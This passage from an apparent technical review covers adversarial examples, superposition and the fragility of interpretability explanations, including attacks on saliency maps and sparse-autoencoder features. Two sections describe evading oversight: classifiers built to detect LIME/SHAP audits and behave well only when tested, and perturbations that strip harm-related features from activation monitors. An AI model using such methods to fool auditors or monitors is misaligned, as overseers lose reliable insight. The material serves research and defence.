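The CIFAR-10 results are easier to judge, because random guessing among its ten equally sized classes would be right 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet draws on 203 original classes, of which 118 are dogs, so always guessing "dog" may do much better than that.

The experiment is most convincing under the fixed rule, which gave every training picture a wrong label. A network that had learned what dogs look like from these pictures would call every dog in the test set a frog. The new network could get 43.7% right only by learning from the faint changes and giving them more weight than the visible animal. If the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing about real frogs from them. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with an adversarially trained network instead,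 and networks trained on those pictures did poorly.

A second experiment tested whether removing the fragile patterns from the data would make ordinary training produce a robust network. For each training picture, the researchers took an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the original just before the last layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered picture the original's label. The altered pictures should therefore contain mainly the patterns that the robust network uses. The researchers also made a comparison set in the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

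| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ℓ₂ budget 0.25 | Accuracy, ℓ₂ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy at the smaller attack budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. Accuracy was still far below that achieved by adversarial training, so training on the rebuilt pictures did not reproduce all of the robust network's behaviour.

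### Objections to the useful-pattern account

The new networks may have learned partly from patterns that people can see. An attack meant to make a network label a dog as "frog" could add a faint trace of green skin or a frog's outline to the picture. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that such robust cues could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. The objection is weaker for the version with fixed targets, because the strongest visible cues in every picture pointed to the wrong answer.

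In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh points out that a pattern can meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of useful but fragile merely because it combines a robust useful pattern, such as the shape of the ears, with meaningless specks that an attacker can change. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that networks could not have learned from the relabelled pictures if all the fragile patterns had been of this kind.

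*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples that the useful-pattern account does not explain. Nakkiran designed them to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. They hardly transferred, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Flaws peculiar to one network therefore exist, but Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to find them. Ordinary attacks usually find perturbations that transfer, which suggests that useful patterns are the more common cause, at least in image classifiers.

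The word "imperceptible" also needs some care, because people may be able to detect some of what the network responds to when asked to look for it, even though they would not use it to name the object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which of several labels a computer had given each one. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

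### The price in accuracy

If fragile patterns predict the label, a network that ignores them should be less accurate on ordinary pictures. Tsipras and colleagues made this argument in 2019, using a simplified example that Ilyas and colleagues later extended.

Suppose measurement A averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Measurement B averages +0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.002. B is tiny but very reliable, since the two averages are ten standard deviations apart. If the measurements vary independently and the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier uses the sign of

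4A + 2,500B

A typical dog scores 4 + 25 = 29, and the classifier makes fewer than one mistake in ten million. But an attacker who can lower B by 0.02 reduces the dog's score to 4 − 25 = −21. A classifier that uses only A is right 97.7% of the time on clean inputs, and changing A by the same amount reduces this only to 97.5%.

In this example the loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because B contains information that A lacks. In Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. They also describe similar data on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training does not find it. The size of the loss therefore depends on the data. A loss of accuracy in practice does not prove that the useful-pattern account is right, because a flaw account could also explain it if adversarial training restricted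 the network so much that it fitted ordinary pictures less well.

### How interference could make a network vulnerable

When features are in superposition, each one slightly affects the readings of others, and the network can suppress this interference by ignoring readings below a threshold. Suppose 20 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the target's threshold is 0.15. If one of the 20 is present in an ordinary picture with a value of 1, that feature adds 0.1 to the target's reading, which the network ignores.

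An attacker can instead raise all 20 features by just 0.1 each. One of them would add 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but together they add 0.2, which passes the threshold. The network now detects a feature that is absent from the picture. Raising the target feature itself by 0.1 would have added only 0.1, so within this limit the attacker does better by changing features that have nothing to do with the target. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write the total as

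Σ δᵢεᵢ,

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and εᵢ is its overlap with the target. They add that false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where an attacker can exploit interference again.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reported the first evidence for this idea. As superposition formed in its small networks, their vulnerability to attack more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. Critics pointed out that this was only a correlation. A network that learns more features may be easier to attack because the attacker has more useful patterns to exploit, whether or not the features overlap.

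Critics also questioned how the experimenters counted features, which was to add up the squares of the weights and divide by the number of neurons. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer would quadruple this count without changing the network's decisions. A defender of the result replied that the toy networks use the same weights to store the features and to read them out, so rescaling the weights would make the output worse. The critic who had raised the problem accepted this, but the measure still doesn't carry over to most other networks.

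Another disagreement concerns network shape. Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. The superposition account seems to predict the opposite if narrow layers have to pack features more tightly. But another reader argued that two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features might have similar amounts of superposition overall. Settling this would require measuring superposition in both kinds of network.

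### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis, of Goodfire, went beyond correlation by varying superposition themselves. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Because superposition works best with sparse features, they controlled it by changing how often each feature appeared. They then measured how much worse each network's output became when an attacker could change the input by 10% of the average input length.

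Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but the arrangement of their features also mattered. Vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Each feature in such a pair interferes only with the other, so an attacker has no large group of small overlaps to add up.

Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse effect by training the toy networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to attack than their remaining superposition would suggest, which may again be due to how their features were arranged.

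In a realistic network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody had a method for changing superposition there directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. The more robust the classifier, the better the autoencoders reconstructed its activations with the same number of active features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation. But reconstruction is an indirect measure, and Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features.

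Bereska and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but measured superposition differently. They calculated how evenly activity was spread over the features, and from this estimated how many neurons the network would need to store its features without interference. In some cases adversarial training increased this number while also making the network more robust, which does not fit a simple version of the account.

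Adversarially trained networks represented more features when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, and fewer when the task was complex or capacity was limited. Gorton and Lewis's experiments both appear to fall into the second group, since their toy networks had only 20 dimensions for 100 features and ResNet18 is fairly small for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Both sets of results can therefore be correct, but robustness does not always require less superposition.

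### Predicting what an attack looks like

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether feature directions predict the details of an attack. In their artificial task, each input gives evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recalculate the right answer after every attack to check that it had not changed. The network must compress all the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

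For a linear network of this kind, the most efficient change that makes class k win over class j is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W_e contains the weights that compress the input, and w_k and w_j are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The change to each input depends on how its direction lines up with the difference between the two classes' directions.

Five classes in two dimensions show the effect. Let the directions for A, B, C, D and E form a pentagon in that order, so that neighbours overlap by about 0.31 and other pairs by −0.81. To turn A into B, the formula gives these relative changes:

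| Class | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to its evidence | −0.69 | +0.69 | +1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |

The largest changes are to C and E, although the attacker wants to affect only the choice between A and B. Suppose an input has 0.60 of evidence for A and 0.50 for B. The network's readings are about 0.75 and 0.69, so it correctly answers A. Adding 0.07 of evidence for C changes the readings to about 0.70 for A and 0.71 for B. The network now answers B, although the input still has 0.60 of evidence for A and 0.50 for B. The change would look arbitrary to a person who did not know the directions.

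Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks PGD found with those the formula predicted. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. The match is partly guaranteed, because PGD follows the gradient and the formula describes the gradient of a linear network. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size they tried. The network could then keep the evidence for every class separate, so any change that altered its answer also altered the right answer.

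The test on real images is more informative because the path from pixels to the last layer is no longer linear. The researchers trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they used the class directions to predict which classes it would make more or less likely, leaving out the original and target classes. When the narrow layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the predictions had a 0.89 correlation with the actual effects. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also made "ship" more likely and "horse" less likely.

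With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation fell to 0.16. The networks with the strongest effect were also poor classifiers, with 58.7% clean accuracy compared with 89.3% for networks with the wider layer. Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, squeezed their activations into a few dimensions. The correlation was 0.14 when the activations effectively used 29 dimensions and 0.79 when they used six.

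Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, and their toy networks demonstrate that it is sufficient. For ordinary image classifiers, the low correlations in wider layers suggest that interference between the classes' directions explains little of what an attack does there. Interference in earlier layers might explain more, but researchers would have to find the features in those layers before they could measure it.

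### Why attacks transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and each account explains this differently. On the flaw account, networks trained on the same task may make the same mistakes. On the useful-pattern account, they learn the same fragile patterns because those patterns are in the data. On the superposition account, they arrange their features in similar ways.

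Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by training five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50 and labelled by the fixed rule. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that scored highest on ordinary test pictures after this training. Nakkiran's examples fit the same pattern, since they did not transfer to other networks and a new network trained on them learned nothing.

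Stevinson and colleagues controlled transfer more directly. In one set of artificial data, the evidence for different classes appeared independently, so each network could arrange its features in many equally good ways. Attacks on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When they made the classes appear in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When every class had fixed neighbours with which it often appeared, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and transfer reached 98%. Two arrangements may still differ by a rotation, but a rotation doesn't change the overlaps between features, so the best attack stays the same.

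Useful patterns alone don't easily explain this result. In all three datasets, the networks had to use the same evidence to find the right answer, but attacks transferred only when the networks also stored that evidence in similar ways. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain the relabelling experiment too. On their view, an altered dog picture contains traces of many real features that interfere with "frog", so another network can learn something true from it.

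The accounts disagree about what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and to how much the attacker may change the input, which would make any network that relies on a fragile pattern vulnerable. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer. Researchers could test this by changing the amount of superposition in a large network without changing its data. So far they have done this only at the last layer or in toy networks.

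### Whether robust networks are easier to explain

If ordinary networks rely on patterns that people cannot see, a simple explanation of their decisions is likely to be wrong. In the example with measurements A and B, the ordinary classifier's gradient is 4 for A and 2,500 for B, so a correct saliency map would highlight B almost exclusively, but a person comparing dogs and cats would notice only A. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that techniques that make saliency maps look cleaner may hide what the network uses, and that developers who want both readable and faithful explanations have to change how they train the network.

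Adversarial training is one such change. Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that neurons in adversarially trained networks correspond to concepts people recognise much more often than neurons in ordinary networks do. This isn't strong evidence for any one of the three accounts, because each can explain it. A robust network might ignore patterns that people can't see, have less superposition to mix up its neurons, or be smoother because of the restrictions on its training.

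Robust networks also tend to produce saliency maps that highlight fewer pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, traced this to the norm that limits the attacker. Training against ℓ∞ attacks in effect penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values, as it does with the weights of a linear classifier. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same ℓ₂ length, so training against ℓ₂ attacks penalises both equally. But their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.42, so training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises the first less, which favours a network whose output depends on one pixel instead of two.

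Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, trained with a close relative of standard adversarial training. As the network and its training data grow and the budget shrinks, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one with low complexity and a small average sum of absolute gradients. In experiments with larger networks, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, a larger ℓ∞ training budget gave sparser gradients. As the explanation predicts, training against ℓ₂ attacks did not make them sparser.

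A sparse saliency map is easier to read, but its sparsity is no reason to think that the network has learned to see as people do, because the penalty favours a few pixels whether or not they belong to the object. Lunk and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which adversarial training made saliency maps sparser and more stable under changes to the input, but sometimes less stable relative to the output.

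Some researchers have instead made a network more readable to see whether it becomes more robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez reported in 2018 that directly penalising a network's input gradients improved both readability and robustness. One would expect this from Lunk and colleagues' argument, since the penalty resembles the one that adversarial training imposes indirectly.

In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) built a network that rates the emotions in film music using concepts people can understand. It first estimates seven qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then predicts each of eight emotions from a weighted sum of them. They compared it with two ordinary networks, one of which had the same seven-neuron layer but wasn't trained to make those neurons represent the seven qualities. They also trained both ordinary networks adversarially.

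Under attack, the interpretable network's errors grew much less than those of the ordinary networks, and about as little as those of the adversarially trained ones. On clean music, its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the ordinary networks and 0.67 and 0.66 for the adversarially trained ones. The network with the unlabelled layer was also vulnerable, so the design alone did not cause the improvement.

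The interpretable network may, however, have been more robust because of its extra training data. It learned its seven qualities from 5,000 rated music clips, while the others trained only on the film music dataset, which has 360. Hoedt and colleagues could separate the effect of the data from that of interpretability by training an ordinary network on the same 5,000 clips to predict something that is not a readable concept. The comparison with adversarial training is also fairly lenient, because they used attacked inputs in only one of every five passes through the data. They tested one kind of model on one task and call for broader experiments before anyone concludes that interpretable networks are generally more robust.

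## Using each area to test the other

Researchers can attack an explanation much as they attack a label. They look for a small change to the input that keeps the network's label the same but produces a very different explanation. This shows how much the explanation depends on details that should not matter. They can also use an explanation to predict an input on which the network will fail, then run the network on it to check.

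### The same label with a different explanation

An attack on an explanation has four steps:

1. Record the network's answer to an input and the explanation of that answer.
2. Fix a perturbation budget and a measure of how much two explanations differ, such as the share of top-scored pixels that they have in common.
3. Search within the budget for the input that changes the explanation most while the answer stays the same.
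4. Report how much of the original explanation is left, and compare this with the effect of random changes of the same size.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, wrote the third step as

max D(I(x), I(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label,

where I(x) is the attribution map for the picture x and D measures the difference between two maps.

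The function min(x₁, x₂) shows why such attacks can work. At (1.00, 1.01), its output is 1.00 and its gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Raising x₁ by 0.02 raises the output only to 1.01, but the gradient becomes 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. A linear classifier is immune to this attack because its gradient is the same for every input.

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three attribution methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, on 512 ImageNet photographs that a classifier called SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. In one photograph of a trailer truck, changes of at most eight brightness steps moved the focus of all three methods' maps to a cloud above the truck without changing the label. They also attacked a method that explains a label by naming the training pictures that influenced it most. On average, only two of the top five pictures remained in the top five after the attack.

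Random changes also had a surprisingly large effect on which pixels scored highest. When every pixel's value moved eight steps up or down at random, on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 top-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the maps hardly changed, because pixels can swap ranks with their neighbours without making a map look different. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also measured how far the centre of each map moved, which more closely matched what people notice. The deliberate attacks moved the centre much farther than random noise did.

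Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the network is fragile, not that the attribution methods are broken. A gradient map describes the network's sensitivity at one input, so the maps before and after an attack can both be correct, as they are for min(x₁, x₂). This is still a problem for a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy, because the maps for two scans that look identical could highlight different places. One defence they suggested was thermometer encoding, which Athalye and colleagues later broke when it was used to protect the network's predicted labels.

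### A model that recognises the test

Someone who controls the model can mislead an auditor without altering the input at all. The altered copies of an input that LIME and SHAP feed to a model often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that take advantage of this:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f makes the decisions the owner wants to hide, and ψ is a harmless substitute. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish real records from copies altered the way LIME or SHAP would alter them.

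One of their datasets contains records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The hidden classifier predicted reoffending from race alone, while the substitute used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set, although the combined classifier made exactly the same decisions as the hidden one. With SHAP, the attack kept race out of first place for 84% of defendants. The combined classifier built to fool SHAP agreed with the hidden one on 91% of defendants, and on only 75% of records in a second dataset.

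LIME and SHAP correctly described how the classifier treated the altered copies, but an auditor would be wrong to assume that it treated real people the same way. In this case, simply comparing its decisions on real records by race would have exposed the bias. The classifier is a small, deliberately built example of a model that behaves well only when tested.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a defence that recognises such classifiers through anomaly detection and corrects their explanations. It found SHAP easier to defend than LIME, because the altered inputs SHAP generates are more realistic. This suggests that auditors should test any model on inputs it can't distinguish from those in ordinary use.

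### One changed word

For language models, researchers have tested whether small changes to a text can alter which sparse autoencoder features are most active on it. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used a version of GCG to choose a single token to replace or add. On harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, the altered texts shared only about 20% to 30% of their top features with the originals. When the attack instead aimed to match the top features of an unrelated text, it nearly doubled the overlap with that text.

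The attack could also switch off about 90% of the individual features the researchers selected. It could not switch on the features that were least active to begin with, many of which probably never respond to any input.

To find out whether the model itself had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations to detect broad concepts, such as whether a request was harmful. The probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often in the altered texts than in the originals. The activations therefore still contained the concept even when the list of features had largely changed, which suggests that much of the instability came from the autoencoder. This evidence is limited because a broad concept can survive while much else in the activations changes. And because the attacks targeted the autoencoder's features, they don't show how well the probes would withstand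 a direct attack.

Replacing a word can also change what a text means, and a good explanation should reflect that change. Some of the texts were news headlines of five to ten tokens, so one replacement changed at least a tenth of the headline. In a fairer test, Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word with a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the top features stayed on the lists, and none of the selected individual features switched on or off. The lists changed even without an attacker, but far less than with one.

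Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended this work to five families of open-weight models, and to transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change, using the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-20 lists that share 10 features contain 30 different features in total, so J is 10/30, or 0.33. Li and colleagues instead divided the number of shared features by the length of one list, which would give 0.5 for the same pair. Their result of about 70% for synonyms corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.54.

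The table gives Ladner and Althoff's average across layers, with the worst layer in brackets. The synonyms replace one word, and the paraphrases reword the sentence but keep the word whose activations the researchers examined.

| Model and method | One synonym | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.54 (0.33) |
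| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.31 (0.20) |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.44 (0.30) |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.38 (0.20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.20 (0.12) |

A score of 0.79 means about 18 of the 20 features stayed on the list, 0.37 means about 11, and 0.13 means about 5. The transcoder was much more stable on GPT-2 and the autoencoder was much more stable on Gemma 2, so neither method is consistently better.

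These scores are the worst cases found by a search, and the reworded sentences themselves may score better. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff ran the model on several rewordings and recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation. They then used PGD to search the box between those limits. If one rewording gives the activations (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), the box also contains (1, 1), which neither rewording produced and perhaps no sentence would.

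Their main example is a request for instructions on how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. One permitted change replaces "someone" with "somebody". Four of the eight most active features on the original request concerned biology, and the search found a point in the box where all four had left the top eight. Three of the original eight remained, so the Jaccard index between the two lists was 3/13, or 0.23. An auditor who saw only the new list might let the request through. But the search found that point among the possible activations, so the example does not show that writing "somebody" would be enough to remove the biology features from the list.

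### Certified explanations

An attack shows only that the overlap can fall at least this far. To find a lower limit on the overlap, Ladner and Althoff used the kind of program that certifies classifiers. They calculated the lowest and highest values each feature could take anywhere in the box. A feature in the original top 20 is certain to stay there if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest value. If S features meet this condition, the Jaccard index is at least S/(40 − S).

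A stable list could still be useless, since an autoencoder that always listed the same 20 harmless features would score a perfect 1. Ladner and Althoff therefore also certified how closely the autoencoder follows the model:

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the box

Here h is the model's activation and SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. An attack gives a lower bound on δ, and the verifier gives an upper bound. On GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the explanations were less faithful there, and the increase was not just a result of loose bounds.

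They then retrained an autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a form of certified training, which penalises the range of errors the verifier can't rule out. This reduced the certified δ by about 90%. The average number of active features on unaltered text also fell from 74 to 14, though the autoencoder reconstructed that text slightly less well.

The feature lists remained unstable even after retraining. Only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay, so the guaranteed minimum Jaccard index was just 0.05 to 0.08. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements. A faithful list of features should change when the model's computation changes, so they expect stable lists only from a robust model.

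This caveat makes the scores in the table hard to interpret, because they combine the instability of the explanation with that of the model. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided part of this problem by requiring the label to stay the same, which Ladner and Althoff's search does not do. Reporting the overlap separately for rewordings that leave the next word unchanged would help, but it would not separate the two completely, since a model can reach the same answer in different ways.

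Attackers can also target monitors that read a model's activations. Developers should therefore test these monitors against people who know how the monitors work, and should not rely on them as the only safeguard.

### When the explanation is part of the model

A concept bottleneck model, such as Hoedt and colleagues' film-music network, chooses a label only from readable concepts, which serve as a built-in explanation. In a bird classifier, one such concept might be whether the beak is curved. If an attacker changes the concepts the model detects, the label changes with them, and the concepts then seem to support the wrong label.

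Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculated how large such a change has to be. If the model gives the correct class y a score of s_y and another class t a score of s_t, the smallest change to the concepts that brings the two level is

δ = (s_y − s_t)(w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²,

where w_y and w_t are the weights of the two classes, and any slightly larger change in that direction makes t win. In a model with 312 concepts and 15 bird species, the average change needed had a length of only 0.46. Each concept runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), so this is equivalent to moving a single concept a little less than halfway.

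Sridhar also proposed a defence that adds a penalty during training when the required change is small. One version raised the distance from 0.46 to 14.3 and lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 70.2%. The paper's abstract claims a distance of over 4,200 with accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but these figures come from different versions, and the one with a distance of about 4,250 had an accuracy of 61.6%. That distance is also impossible under the paper's definition, because two sets of 312 numbers between 0 and 1 can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart, so it is not a meaningful measure of how hard the model is to attack.

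This attack changes the label, so it tests the model's robustness, not the stability of its explanation. The choice among 15 species depends on 14 differences between scores, so the 312 concepts can change in at least 298 independent directions without affecting those differences. An attacker who could move the concepts in those directions, which is probably possible, could change the explanation without changing the label.

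### Predicting a failure

An explanation can be stable and still be wrong, so a more demanding test is to use it to predict an input on which the network will fail. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021). They altered the internal representation of an image generator instead of altering pixels directly, which produced attacks with features that people could see and describe. They used these features to predict which things a classifier wrongly associated with a class, then tested the predictions by pasting one ordinary photograph into another.

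If the generated features that make a classifier answer "gibbon" all look like rope, then a photograph of a rope pasted beside a panda should also produce "gibbon". A generated picture may also contain faint patterns that people can't see, and those could be fooling the classifier instead. Nobody optimised the photograph to fool the classifier, so if it also produces "gibbon", the rope is a much more likely cause.

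Researchers can also make predictions from a network's internals. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict two opposite mistakes. Stevinson and colleagues used the directions of a classifier's classes to predict the side effects of attacks, though this method worked poorly in wider layers.

Explanations can also guide repairs. In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) used LIME to find parts of a picture that a classifier relied on but a reference model did not. They masked those parts, trained the classifier to be less sensitive to them, and report substantial gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their training also included adversarial examples, which improve robustness by themselves, so only gains beyond those from the same adversarial training without LIME support the explanations.

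### Why a confirmed prediction counts for more

A plausible label is weak evidence for an explanation because wrong explanations often have plausible labels too. Suppose a researcher gives an explanation a 50% chance of being right, and 90% of right explanations and 80% of wrong ones have plausible labels. Finding such a label raises the chance to only 53%. Now suppose that the failure an explanation predicts occurs for 60% of right explanations and 2% of wrong ones. Confirming the failure raises the chance from 50% to 97%. These numbers are invented, but real labels can be this uninformative. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders got almost the same label scores as fully trained ones.

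The advantage largely disappears if researchers try many predictions and report only the successes. If each wrong prediction has a 2% chance of coming true, 50 of them have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Researchers should therefore write down their predictions beforehand and report all the results. Pasting a rope over part of a panda might change the label just by hiding part of the panda, so they should also paste an unrelated object of the same size in the same place as a control.

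A confirmed prediction also supports only the part of the explanation it was based on. The rope experiment would show that ropes push the classifier towards "gibbon", but not whether the classifier detects ropes or any long, thin shape. Gao and colleagues' predictions were more informative because they specified the direction of the error, and fewer alternative mechanisms would have produced the same two errors.

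### Comparison with black-box search

Even when an explanation helps a tester find a real failure, the tester might have found it without the explanation. Anyone who gave Gao and colleagues' model longer and longer lists would have discovered one of its weaknesses, but the effect of an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment is much harder to guess.

If one input in 10,000 makes a model fail, random testing takes 10,000 attempts on average to find one. If researchers use an explanation to choose inputs and half of those inputs make the model fail, they need two attempts on average. But this comparison overstates the explanation's advantage, because good black-box attackers use earlier results to choose new inputs, and researchers may have run the model thousands of times to produce the explanation. A fair comparison would give both methods the same total computing and count how many different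 failures each finds.

Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but the flaws there were planted and the investigator often ignored useful clues. Explanations might do better at finding failures that require a rare combination of conditions, such as the bracket in the comment, because a black-box search gets little guidance until it meets most of those conditions.
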